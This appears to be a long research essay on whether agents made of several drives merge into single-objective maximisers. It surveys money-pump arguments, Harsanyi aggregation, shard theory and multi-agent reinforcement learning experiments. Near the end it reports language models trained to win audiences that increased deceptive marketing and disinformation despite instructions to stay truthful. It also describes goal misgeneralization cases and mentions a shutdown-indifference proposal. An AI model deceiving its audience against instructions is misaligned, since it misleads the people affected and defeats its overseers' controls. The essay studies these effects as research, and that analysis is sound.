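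The numbers won't always balance. If the chance of receiving mushroom is 80%, waiving both vetoes lowers John's average from 1.8 to 1.4, because he gives way four times as often as David. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. Before the pizza arrives, the pair could draw a random number so that John waives his veto with a probability of only one in four, while David always waives his. They then eat anchovy 20% of the time, as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom another 20% of the time. John's average rises to 2, and David's rises from 1.4 to 1.6.

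If the draw lets John keep his veto, mushroom and anchovy stay unranked, but this no longer matters because both now rank below pepperoni, so a utility function can give them the same number. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever one option beats another and a third can't be ranked against either, some deal of this kind shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Only a utility maximiser's preferences leave no such deal to make. If so, a committee should turn into a single-objective agent whenever its members can bargain.

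### What the deal requires

The deal fails if John and David can break it once they know which pizza they have. John loses a point if he allows the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David loses a point if he allows the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so each would rather veto the swap he agreed to allow. If both foresee this, neither will make a concession in return for the other's promise, and they are back at 1.5 and 2 points.

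They might keep the deal anyway if they often eat together. One of them gains a point tonight by breaking it, but if the deal then ends, he loses half a point on average at every later dinner. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of another dinner after each one is at least two in three. The drives in one animal meet constantly, so they could plausibly enforce deals this way, provided that a drive can remember a broken promise and respond to it, which a simple urge to eat probably can't.

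The deal also requires similar beliefs. Suppose John thinks mushroom is 80% likely, while David thinks anchovy is 80% likely. Each then expects to give way more often than the other, and no lottery over the two waivers appeals to both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this problem but add that people with different beliefs can make other deals, such as bets and insurance.

Their last, stranger assumption is that John and David look ahead when they make the deal, but then accept or refuse each trade without considering what they might get later. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes sense if something else, such as a designer, natural selection or a training process, sets the preferences beforehand. In that case the parts don't have to bargain or trust each other. But the argument then depends on selection, so it covers only the choices that the agent or its ancestors actually faced.

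The argument does not require rivals. The offers could come from a trader, or from a forest where different foods ripen in different weeks. But other agents could speed up the process. Wentworth and Lorell note that a third party could arrange such a deal and take a share of the gains, as financial firms do for their clients.

### Avoiding losses without ranking everything

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, rejects the conclusion that incomplete preferences must disappear. He hopes to build AI systems that let people shut them down, by giving them no preference between being shut down earlier or later. That plan would fail if capable agents always completed their preferences.

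Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that money-pump arguments, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

An agent that has the pair's original preferences and chooses arbitrarily when it can't rank two options might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, ending up with a worse pizza than it started with. To prevent this, Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never settles for an option it ranks below one it has already turned down, so an agent that has given up pepperoni refuses mushroom.

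He extends this to future trades with what he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades, rejects any that ends worse than another available one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If it has mushroom and knows it can get pepperoni by first trading for anchovy, it won't keep the mushroom, so it gets the benefit of John and David's deal without completing its preferences.

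Thornley concludes that the original argument faces a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss without changing its preferences, while one that doesn't look ahead won't notice the loss, so it has no reason to change them.

Wentworth replied that real agents don't know which trades will come up. Suppose accepting anchovy gives only a one in four chance of later swapping it for pepperoni. For John, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, less than the 2 he gets from mushroom. For David, it is worth 2.75, compared with 1 for mushroom. Thornley would say that the agent can't rank the gamble against mushroom, so it does nothing wrong by choosing either.

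A critic found this unsatisfying and suggested that the agent should always trade mushroom for anchovy. After the trade, it either gets pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, or keeps anchovy, which it doesn't rank below mushroom, so the trade can leave it better off but not worse off.

Thornley answered that this principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone can't rank a career in music against one in accounting, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. A coin toss would give her music minus a dollar on heads and accounting plus a dollar on tails. By the critic's principle, music for certain beats the coin toss, because it is a dollar better on heads and unranked on tails. But the coin toss also beats accounting for certain, because it is unranked on heads and a dollar better on tails. Music therefore beats accounting, but swapping the two careers in the argument shows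 that accounting also beats music.

The example persuasively defends the Caprice Rule as a way to choose, but it doesn't show that an agent would keep its incomplete preferences, as Thornley concedes. An agent has a reason to protect a clear preference, but if it can't rank two options, it may not mind acquiring a preference between them. It might therefore come to rank them even though it has no reason to.

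### Does a history of choices fill the gaps?

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a similar formal rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans acceptable under its preferences, rules out any that are strictly worse than an earlier alternative, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome.

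He then asks whether the agent's past choices would gradually complete its preferences. This can happen to some extent when the agent gets options it hadn't foreseen. If it has given up pepperoni for anchovy and someone unexpectedly offers mushroom, it has to refuse, even though it can't rank anchovy against mushroom. To an observer, it would seem to prefer anchovy.

Petersen proves that this process has a limit. Suppose an agent can rank any two pizzas and any two films, but never a pizza against a film. However many choices it has already made, it can still choose freely between the best pizza and the best film. The proof assumes that if the agent can compare A with B and B with C, it can also compare A with C. John and David's full menu violates this assumption, because they both rank cheese below mushroom and below anchovy but disagree about whether mushroom or anchovy is better. So the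 limit may not hold for preferences that arise from vetoes.

Wentworth raised a different objection, that an agent which chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it will act from then on as if its preferences were complete. On his reading, Petersen's rule fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at once instead of one by one. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it might choose the water if it faced the same choice again.

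How much this matters depends on how far ahead the animal plans. A mule that chose one plan for its whole life would behave like a single-objective agent, and no later observation could tell them apart. If the mule planned one meal at a time, which is much closer to how real animals plan, the difference would show within a week or so.

### Adding up the parts' utilities

If the parts do merge, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955) restricts the result. Suppose that each part maximises expected utility, that the whole does too, that they agree on the probabilities, and that the whole prefers any option that every part prefers. Then the utility function of the whole must be a weighted sum of the parts' functions, apart from a constant:

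U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + …

A gamble's utility, both for each part and for the whole, is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The only way to combine the parts' utilities that always preserves this averaging is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results.

With equal weights, John and David's combined utilities are 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni, the same order as in their deal. If John's utility counts double, mushroom and anchovy tie at 5 and pepperoni gets 8. That matches their deal when mushroom was 80% likely, which used a lottery to decide whether John gave way.

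Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently on theories of agency, thinks that merging agents by weighting their utilities is too rigid. He imagines that Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, with every extra slice worth as much to them as the last. If a merged agent gives one person's utility even slightly more weight, it will give that person all the cake. With equal weights, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny bribe could make it give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but a utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results, and whoever lost would have a strong incentive to back out.

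A commenter objected that people who really valued cake this way would be happy with an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose two such people share 12 units of resources. It takes one unit to bring a cake to one of them and two units to bring a cake to the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who needs fewer units per cake. If they split the resources evenly, each gets six cakes or three, an average of 4.5. If everything goes to the one who needs fewer units, each gets 12 cakes or none, an average of 6.

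The problem also shrinks if each extra cake is worth less than the last. Suppose utility is the square root of the number of cakes a person gets. A merged agent that weights Alice and Bob equally then divides ten cakes evenly. Doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two.

Ngo accepted these points but replied that such deals break down under slightly less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would each benefit from lying about costs while they bargained. Whoever ended up with no cake would want to leave. Alice's friends could also draw Bob's resources towards her by offering the merged agent cheap food on condition that she eats it. His strongest objection therefore concerns honesty and enforcement, as with the pizza deal, rather than the form of Harsanyi's sum.

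### Rules that hold a coalition together

Ngo proposes that an agent's parts, when they have different goals, should agree on a decision procedure that each part does best by following honestly. He calls the result coalitional agency. For example, if Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece, Alice can guarantee herself what she considers half the cake by cutting it evenly.

Even this rule can be manipulated. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows Bob cares only about chocolate. She could offer him one piece with 51% of the chocolate and another with the remaining chocolate and all the vanilla. Bob would take the first, and she would keep almost three quarters of the cake. Procedures that prevent such tricks are hard to find, and Ngo doesn't expect them to exist for every problem.

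For a single mind, he suggests different procedures for different tasks. The parts could estimate what is likely to happen by trading on a prediction market, where more accurate forecasters would profit. They could hold an auction for the right to act. A drive for safety that expects a benefit of 4 from staying at home shouldn't bid 7 to beat a drive for food, because it would pay more than winning was worth. In Humphrys's simulated creature, by contrast, the agent with the highest number took control without paying anything, so an agent that could pick its own number would have reason to exaggerate.

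The parts could decide what the whole should value by each casting a ballot and then drawing one at random to settle the result. This encourages compromise. For example, suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes, and each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get. Each has an expected utility of about 1.6 if both vote to take all the cakes for themselves, but about 2.2 if both vote for an even split. However, a part may start with an extreme demand so that the others offer it more to change its position.

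A mind that worked this way might never become an agent with a single objective. Its choices would depend on which drive won each auction and which drive's ballot was drawn, so one short utility function might not predict them. Ngo suspects that ideal bargaining between utility maximisers would often lead to something like this arrangement, but he calls the work vague and tentative.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit also wants a theory of agents made of other agents, such as a company made of departments or a person made of conflicting desires. He thinks it makes sense to speak of agents at both levels if attributing beliefs and goals to the parts and to the whole helps predict what they do. The theory should describe both levels with the same kind of mathematical object and cover cases in which the whole gains power at its parts' expense. He observes that some people seem to run their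 minds as an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he aims for an arrangement that his different desires can trust. An outside observer might see one steady objective in either case, but the suppressed motives could return if the dominant part of the mind weakened.

Kulveit's post calls for such a theory but doesn't supply one. A commenter sketched a toy version in which a choice counts as intentional if it is the single best choice under some beliefs and some utility function. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. A player might have good reason to toss a coin, for instance if it believes the other player can anticipate any definite choice. But tossing two coins can't be the single best choice for the pair considered as one utility maximiser, so each player can have a goal even though the pair has none.

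### Influence that follows accurate predictions

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parts agree about probabilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch studied what happens when they don't, in a framework called negotiable reinforcement learning. Two parties with different beliefs want to build one agent that serves them both, so that neither could expect to do better without the other expecting to do worse. Critch found that the agent should shift influence towards whichever party predicts events better. After each observation, the agent multiplies the weight it gives each party's goals by the probability that party had assigned to what happened.

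Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 80% each day, Bob thinks it is 20%, and they start with equal weights. After one wet day, Alice's weight is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80% of the total. After two wet days, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. Both accept this arrangement at the start because each expects to win the bet.

The same rule explains why John and David couldn't find a deal when each thought he would probably be the one to make a sacrifice. If mushroom arrives, John's prediction was right and he gets 80% of the weight. The merged agent then values mushroom at 1.8 and anchovy at 1.4, so it keeps the mushroom. If anchovy arrives, David gets 80% and the merged agent keeps the anchovy. The vetoes therefore already produced the outcomes a merged agent would have chosen.

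Critch's rule weakens the claim that bargaining produces single-objective agents. An agent that follows the rule has a definite policy, but the weights in its utility function change whenever its parts predicted an observation differently. It might prefer one of two pizzas in March and the other in April, even though neither pizza has changed. The weights settle only if one part gains nearly all the influence or the parts come to make the same predictions. Drives that share one model of the world, as shard theorists suppose, would make the same predictions from the start, so they should merge more easily than drives with different models.

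### When pooling can benefit every part

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove theorems about when several parts can all gain by acting as one. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes and treat the outcomes it makes likely as those it favours. An outcome's utility to part i is the logarithm of the probability that part i gives it, log Pᵢ(o). They chose this measure because standard language-model training rewards giving a high log-probability to the text that comes next.

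The parts combine by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A part benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

Suppose a jay's drives for food and safety both favour the forest edge but differ on the clearing and the thicket. With equal weights, they combine as follows.

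| Place | Food drive | Safety drive | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Clearing | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| Thicket | 1% | 19% | 5% |

Each drive's expected utility rises from about −0.54 to −0.51. Each drive's second choice becomes less likely, but the edge becomes more likely than either drive would have made it alone.

Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, pooling can't help one part without hurting another, because the pooled probability lies between those of the parts. If both drives favour the edge, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different places, both lose.

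Averaging the probabilities also fails, however many outcomes there are. It amounts to letting one part, picked at random, decide alone. In the jay's case, averaging would leave the edge at 80% and give the clearing and the thicket 10% each, so the expected value for both drives would be about −0.81. Multiplication does better because an outcome stays likely only if every part gives it at least some support.

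Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of parts are so incompatible that no choice of weights benefits them all. A part can also gain from joining a larger group while one of its own subparts loses. For example, a person may benefit from belonging to a productive team while their desire to sleep is less well satisfied. But where every part does gain, some arrangement that benefits them all remains possible after a small change in the pooled agent's behaviour.

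Lee and colleagues apply their model to characters that a language model can play. If training gives more weight to a helpful character while keeping the language model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, then either characters similar to it must lose influence or characters opposed to it must gain some to offset the change. Forum writers had already described such a pattern, in which training a model to be helpful can make the opposite character easier to bring out, and called it the Waluigi effect after a video-game villain.

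These results don't show that real networks contain subagents. Another of the theorems shows that any set of probabilities can be written as a product of any number of different parts. Researchers could therefore divide even a simple program with one objective into a hundred parts. To show that such a division is meaningful, they would need to find the parts in the network's workings or show that the parts predict how it behaves after further training. Lee and colleagues say that the parts in their model needn't correspond to any circuit or character inside a trained network.

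The measure of benefit is also rather narrow. The jay's drives gained because pooling made a shared favourite more certain, so the example shows little about how drives with different favourites would resolve the conflict. The theorems describe a single choice, so they identify coalitions that every part would have reason to join, but don't show whether training would produce them. The outcomes could include actions by other agents, but the proofs don't depend on that.

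### Drives that reorganise themselves

An agent's parts could also merge because the agent thinks about its values and simplifies them. Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Kulveit mentions value systematization among the problems that a theory of hierarchical agency should help solve.

For example, a woman who loves her dog, puts out food for stray cats and can't bear to see a lame horse may decide that her real aim is to prevent animal suffering. She then has one rule in place of three habits, and she can apply it to animals she has never thought about. It could also lead her to spend her dog's food money on a shelter that helps more animals.

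Under a deal like John and David's, her love for her dog would remain as a term in the sum, and it would have agreed to the deal only if it expected to gain. Systematization doesn't protect the original drive in this way. The drive may become just an example of the new value and lose whenever the two conflict. But a strong attachment may also survive the new theory, as it does in many people who sincerely hold impartial moral views and still spend most of their money on their families.

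Alex Turner, one of the founders of shard theory, expects many shard-based minds to eventually become expected-utility maximisers. He imagines an agent with one shard that cares about dogs and another that cares about diamonds. If the dog shard makes the agent daydream about dogs at work, the agent may end up with fewer of both. Both shards would favour a way of deciding that avoids this waste, and Turner expects the agent to adopt such a method if it has enough time and can modify itself.

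Turner calls this a fairly mild claim, because he thinks the shards would choose the utility function to serve what they already care about. They would reject one if they foresaw that maximising it would fill the universe with tiny objects that only technically counted as dogs and diamonds. Shard theory and the single-objective view are then partly compatible, since reward could build many context-bound drives and reflection could later combine them.

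A critic asked whether the shards would choose a utility function well. They might be too simple to foresee its consequences, and competition with other agents might force them to commit to one before they were ready. Other agents could also make merging the shards into one objective more attractive, since an agent with an explicit utility function could more easily combine with others like it. These are the main ways other agents would affect Turner's argument, which otherwise considers an agent on its own.

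The argument relies heavily on self-modification. A person who daydreams at work can resolve to stop but can't remove the habit, and evolution gave other animals even less control over their drives. A program that could edit its own parameters might merge its drives much faster. Even then, Turner expects it to concentrate on situations it is likely to meet, because working out a policy for strange ones would waste effort. Such an agent could act on a single objective in familiar situations, but its old drives could still conflict in new ones.

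## What experiments with agents trained together show

Theorems about bargaining and selection show what could happen to an agent's drives under stated assumptions. Researchers can also train artificial agents in groups and observe the results. Most of these experiments were designed to measure skill or cooperation, so they usually provide only indirect evidence about how the agents' goals are structured.

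### Learning while others learn

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn in a shared environment. After each step, each program gets its own reward, a single number, and adjusts itself to get more. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 2 and the other loses 1.

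Betraying earns one point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the partner does. Over many rounds, the best choice depends on how the partner reacts, and the partner is learning too. A learner may cooperate because it has found that its partner returns cooperation. If the partner then learns to betray, cooperating loses a point every round, even though the rules haven't changed. Standard methods assume an environment that stays the same, which is one reason learners that each pursue their own reward often end up betraying each other.

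The reward is a single number, but it need not become the agent's utility function, as the maze network's pull towards the corner showed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded in a video game only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

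That agent played alone, but a partner can have the same effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent rewarded only for visiting several places in the right order. In some training episodes, a partner visited the places correctly and disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. When the researchers then gave it a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

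This is good evidence that training with other agents can leave an agent with an aim that differs from its reward. It is not evidence of competing drives, because a single tendency to follow explains everything the agent did. It also doesn't show that the agent adopted its partner's goal. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this kind of agent, reports that the agent will repeat an incorrect path even after the demonstrator has left. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had memorised a path or the order of the places. To find out, they suggest moving the places when the demonstrator leaves, while keeping the order the same. An agent that had memorised only the path would go to the old locations.

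### Richer strategies from an unchanged reward

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, a game of hide-and-seek. One team hid, the other searched, and both could move objects. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. The reward stayed the same throughout, but the strategies went through six phases, each of which put new pressure on the opposing team to adapt.

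The result confirms that opponents that adapt can create the new situations Ruthenis's argument needs. But it doesn't show that the hiders came to want only to stay out of sight. A hider that locks a ramp may be planning against the seekers, or it may have a habit of locking ramps because this used to precede a reward.

One could test a hider's objective by putting it in an arena with a ramp but no seekers. If its only objective were to stay out of sight, it would have no reason to touch the ramp once it had learned that nobody was searching. Baker and colleagues instead tested whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks, which measures the agents' abilities, not their objectives.

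Work on language models has mostly followed the same pattern. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The models gained reasoning skills that transferred broadly beyond the games. Self-play kept producing improvement while training against a fixed opponent failed, so the opponent's adaptation mattered, but again for the models' skill.

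"Self-play" also covers methods that involve no rival in the ordinary sense. *SPADE*'s (2026) survey of earlier work includes a word game between opponents and a method in which a language model grades its own answers and learns from the grades. Only the word game clearly puts the learner among other agents, so we can't conclude that other agents shaped a model just because it trained by self-play.

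### Rewards that evolve in groups

In most experiments the designers choose the reward. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let part of it evolve. Their agents change on two timescales. On the fast one, each agent learns to maximise the sum of what it earns in the game and an inner reward:

rᵢ = rᵢᴱ + uᵢ(f₁, f₂, …, f₅)

Here rᵢᴱ is agent i's reward from the game, and each f measures how well one of the five players has been doing. In the more successful version, f is a running total of a player's game rewards that fades by 2.5% per step, so an apple eaten 27 steps ago counts about half as much as one eaten now. The function u is a very small neural network. On the slow timescale, selection copies and mutates the network's weights according to how much game reward the agents using it earn.

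The agents played two games, each lasting 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents destroy the supply if they quickly pick every apple. In both games, agents could fine each other.

Wang and colleagues drew five players at a time from a population of 50 and varied who played with whom and who shared an inner reward.

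| Players | Inner reward | Group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | Each agent has its own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Grouped by recent cooperation | None | Same as random players with none |
| Grouped by recent cooperation | Each agent has its own | Very high in both games |
| Random | All five share one | About as high as the grouped agents with their own |

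The first four rows fit the theorems on evolved preferences, in which random meetings favour self-interest and meetings between similar types favour some concern for others. The agents needed both grouping and an inner reward that responded to how the others were doing.

The last row depends on a different kind of selection. Wang and colleagues evolved the inner rewards separately from the networks that chose actions. They selected each inner reward by the total earnings of the five agents that shared it, and each action network by its own agent's earnings. They compare the shared reward to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well.

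Agents developed different inner rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' success rewarding. In Harvest, the two main weights became large and opposite in sign. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a more complex rule that also discouraged others from taking too many apples. One could describe a Harvest agent as having both a generous drive and a suspicious one.

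However, Wang and colleagues designed the agent to learn from the sum of all these terms. They also gave each network separate parts for predicting its game reward and its inner reward, so finding two value signals in such a network would show only that the designers had put them there. The experiment is strong evidence that social conditions affect which rewards evolve, but it can't show whether agents would develop one objective or several if nobody had decided how to combine the rewards.

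*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds concern for relatives directly into the reward. The resulting behaviour matched Hamilton's rule, under which an animal helps a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the animal's own loss. An agent with a single reward can thus treat relatives and strangers differently. The researchers left a more open-ended environment to future work.

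### Fearful and sociable prey

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators in a square enclosure. Every animal inherited four numbers from its parent, with some mutation. These determined how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Each newborn learned its behaviour from scratch. The simulation did not assign fitness scores. Animals that ran out of energy died, and those with plenty were more likely to reproduce.

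Each animal's inherited weights set a fixed exchange rate between its needs. Suppose a prey animal has a weight of 10 for eating and −20 for seeing predators. The simulation multiplies the predator weight by 0.1 and by the closeness of the nearest predator, which runs from 0 to 1. A step at a closeness of 0.5 therefore subtracts 1 from the animal's reward, and ten such steps cancel out the reward from one piece of food.

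Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version of the simulation five times. Each run lasted over ten million steps and about 470 to 500 generations of prey. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which amounts to fear. But in two of the five runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing them, along with a strong liking for the company of other prey.

Both types could appear in the same population. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One lived in larger groups, and the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The two coexisted for millions of steps, although the more solitary lineage eventually became more numerous.

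Social life therefore produced different motives in different animals, but each animal still learned from a single weighted sum whose weights stayed fixed for life. Evidence about groups often misleads in this way, because a population with many kinds of objective can consist entirely of individuals that have one each.

The predators show that reward can differ from fitness. They had to eat prey to live and reproduce, yet when Kanagawa and Doya gave them large mouths, which made hunting easy, they often evolved a negative reward for eating. Restraint may have helped by preserving the supply of prey. In one run with large mouths, predators with a strong reward for eating died out after the number of prey suddenly fell.

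Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pits that drained 10 units of energy from an animal. In all five reported runs, the animals evolved to like the sight of the pits rather than fear it, probably because uneaten food collected around the edges. The comparison suggests that active hunters matter to the evolution of fear, but pits also differ from predators because they don't move and animals often survive them. The animals in the pit world still lived among hundreds of others, whose company they evolved to dislike, so the comparison doesn't show how living alone differs from living with others.

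### Cooperation without a reward for it

Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate when their only reward was their own payoff. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds, and the learners had to work out from their partner's moves what kind of partner they had.

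The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the setup at a time. The learners ended up betraying each other if they were told at the start of each game which partner they faced, or if they met only other learners.

To explain this, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages. An agent trained only against the varied programs learned to identify its partner during a game and adjust to it. This made it exploitable, and when they froze it and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. With one training method, the new agent averaged about 1.25 points a round, compared with the 1 point that each player gets from mutual cooperation. Finally, they trained two such exploiters against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. This last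 stage was less reliable with the more standard method, and some pairs later fell back into mutual betrayal.

A trained learner could seem to have two social drives, since it cooperates with other learners but often betrays a program that doesn't reward cooperation. Its own payoff can explain both behaviors. Betraying earns an extra point now, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner will respond to it later. The experiment shows with trained networks what the example of the jay and its rival showed with invented numbers, that other agents can reverse what an agent does without changing its objective.

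One of the two training methods also shows how pursuing a goal can leave a habit behind. The agent chooses an action a with probability

π(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(βQ(a))

where p(a) is how likely its network thinks it is to take that action, judging by past games, and Q(a) is the payoff it expects after simulating the next 15 rounds. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so each calculation changes behaviour only slightly. If the network expects to cooperate half the time and cooperation promises 10 more points than betrayal, the chance of cooperating rises to 52.5%.

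The network then learns from the new games, so it comes to expect itself to cooperate slightly more often. If the advantage stayed at 10 points and every new network copied the latest behaviour exactly, 30 repetitions would raise the chance of cooperating to about 95%. By then, most of the tendency to cooperate would come from p, the habit, and little from the current calculation. The real networks also learned from older games, which slows the change. Reversing the payoffs after training would show how long the habit lasted once cooperation was no longer the better choice.

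### Language models that arrive with social habits

Unlike the agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, which had no knowledge of people, language models have already learned from human text, and companies have usually trained them to be considerate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether that background would keep them from becoming selfish, as agents trained together usually do.

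They trained several openly available models on three two-player games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed "A" and "B" so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to Alice and 1 each to Bob, and ten books with those values reversed. If each asks only for the items they value highly, both get 100. If both ask for everything, the rules split every item equally and both get 55. But whichever of these the other player does, a player gets 5 more by asking for everything. The third game added conversation.

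With standard training on each model's own reward, average payoffs fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. Piche and colleagues also found that the resulting greedy models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training, because it was too cooperative.

This is some of the better evidence that training gradually removes drives that reduce reward. The models started with a tendency to cooperate, the games penalised it, and it stopped guiding their play. The other agents were essential because generosity reduced reward only when a partner could take advantage of it. But the result covers only behaviour in the games the models trained on. A shard theorist would expect the old tendency to survive in other settings, such as a conversation with a user who needs help, and falling payoffs in a bargaining game can't rule that out.

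Piche and colleagues' remedy was to change the training signal. Their method, Advantage Alignment, starts from each action's "advantage", meaning how much better the agent does after that action than it would on average. It then adds a term that depends on the partner:

A₁ + βγA₂ × (recent total of A₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the action's advantages for the agent and its partner, γ is the discount for time, and β sets the weight of the added term. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and a generous action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the agent's recent total is 2, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes the action more likely. If the recent total is −2, the result is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes it less likely.

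The agent therefore learns to be generous when things have gone well and to withhold generosity when they have gone badly. In the experiments, models trained this way earned higher joint payoffs, and a fixed copy of such a model resisted exploitation by a greedy one that trained against it. The generosity and the withholding both came from one formula meant to serve the agent's own long-term payoff, though someone who saw only the finished model might describe it as having a kind drive and a vengeful drive. This is another reason not to count drives by listing an agent's behaviors.

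Competition for an audience can also reward behaviour that a model has instructions to avoid. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models deceived and spread disinformation even when they had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

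The models may have learned to aim at winning, or they may have learned a habit of exaggerating that happened to win. Testing them with an audience that visibly prefers plain facts would help show which. A model that aims at winning should switch to plain facts as soon as it learns what the audience prefers, while a model with the habit should keep exaggerating for a while.

### A test that could separate the views

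None of these experiments measures whether learning among other agents makes an agent's goals more unified. To measure that, researchers could train copies of one network with the same reward, some alone and some among other learners, then test all of them in the same new situations. The training task would have to be something an agent can do with or without rivals, such as foraging. Hide-and-seek, which Baker and colleagues used, wouldn't work because it can't be played alone.

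A third group would make the results easier to interpret. Living among others also gives an agent more varied experience, and that variety might matter more than the presence of other agents. The third group could train among recordings of other agents' movements, which would look much the same but wouldn't react to the learner. If these agents developed goals like those of the agents with live companions, the reactions of others would not explain those goals.

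Brown and Young have done much of the first measurement, though only with solitary agents. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Some agents had the same target throughout training, while others switched to a second one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that the agents had never trained on.

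Brown and Young asked whether one score per object could explain all these choices. In their model, the chance that an agent prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point above B and B one point above C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. No such scores can fit circular preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

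This is an impressive result for the single-objective view, because nothing in the training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. One score for each of the 24 objects predicts most of an agent's 276 pairwise preferences. Shard theorists can point out that the agents always chose in the same kind of maze, so the experiment hardly tested whether the scores change with the setting. The wrong predictions could be near-ties, where chance decides which object comes out ahead, or real cycles. Counting the cycles among the 2,024 possible sets of three objects would help show which. If an agent's preferences were random, about a quarter of these sets would be circular.

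If rivals select for consistency, agents trained together should have fewer preference cycles than agents trained alone. But this requires rivals that can exploit a cycle. In hide-and-seek and the prisoner's dilemma, no player can offer another a series of swaps that returns it to its starting point, so neither game tests the money-pump argument. A test would need at least some training environments with agents that trade.

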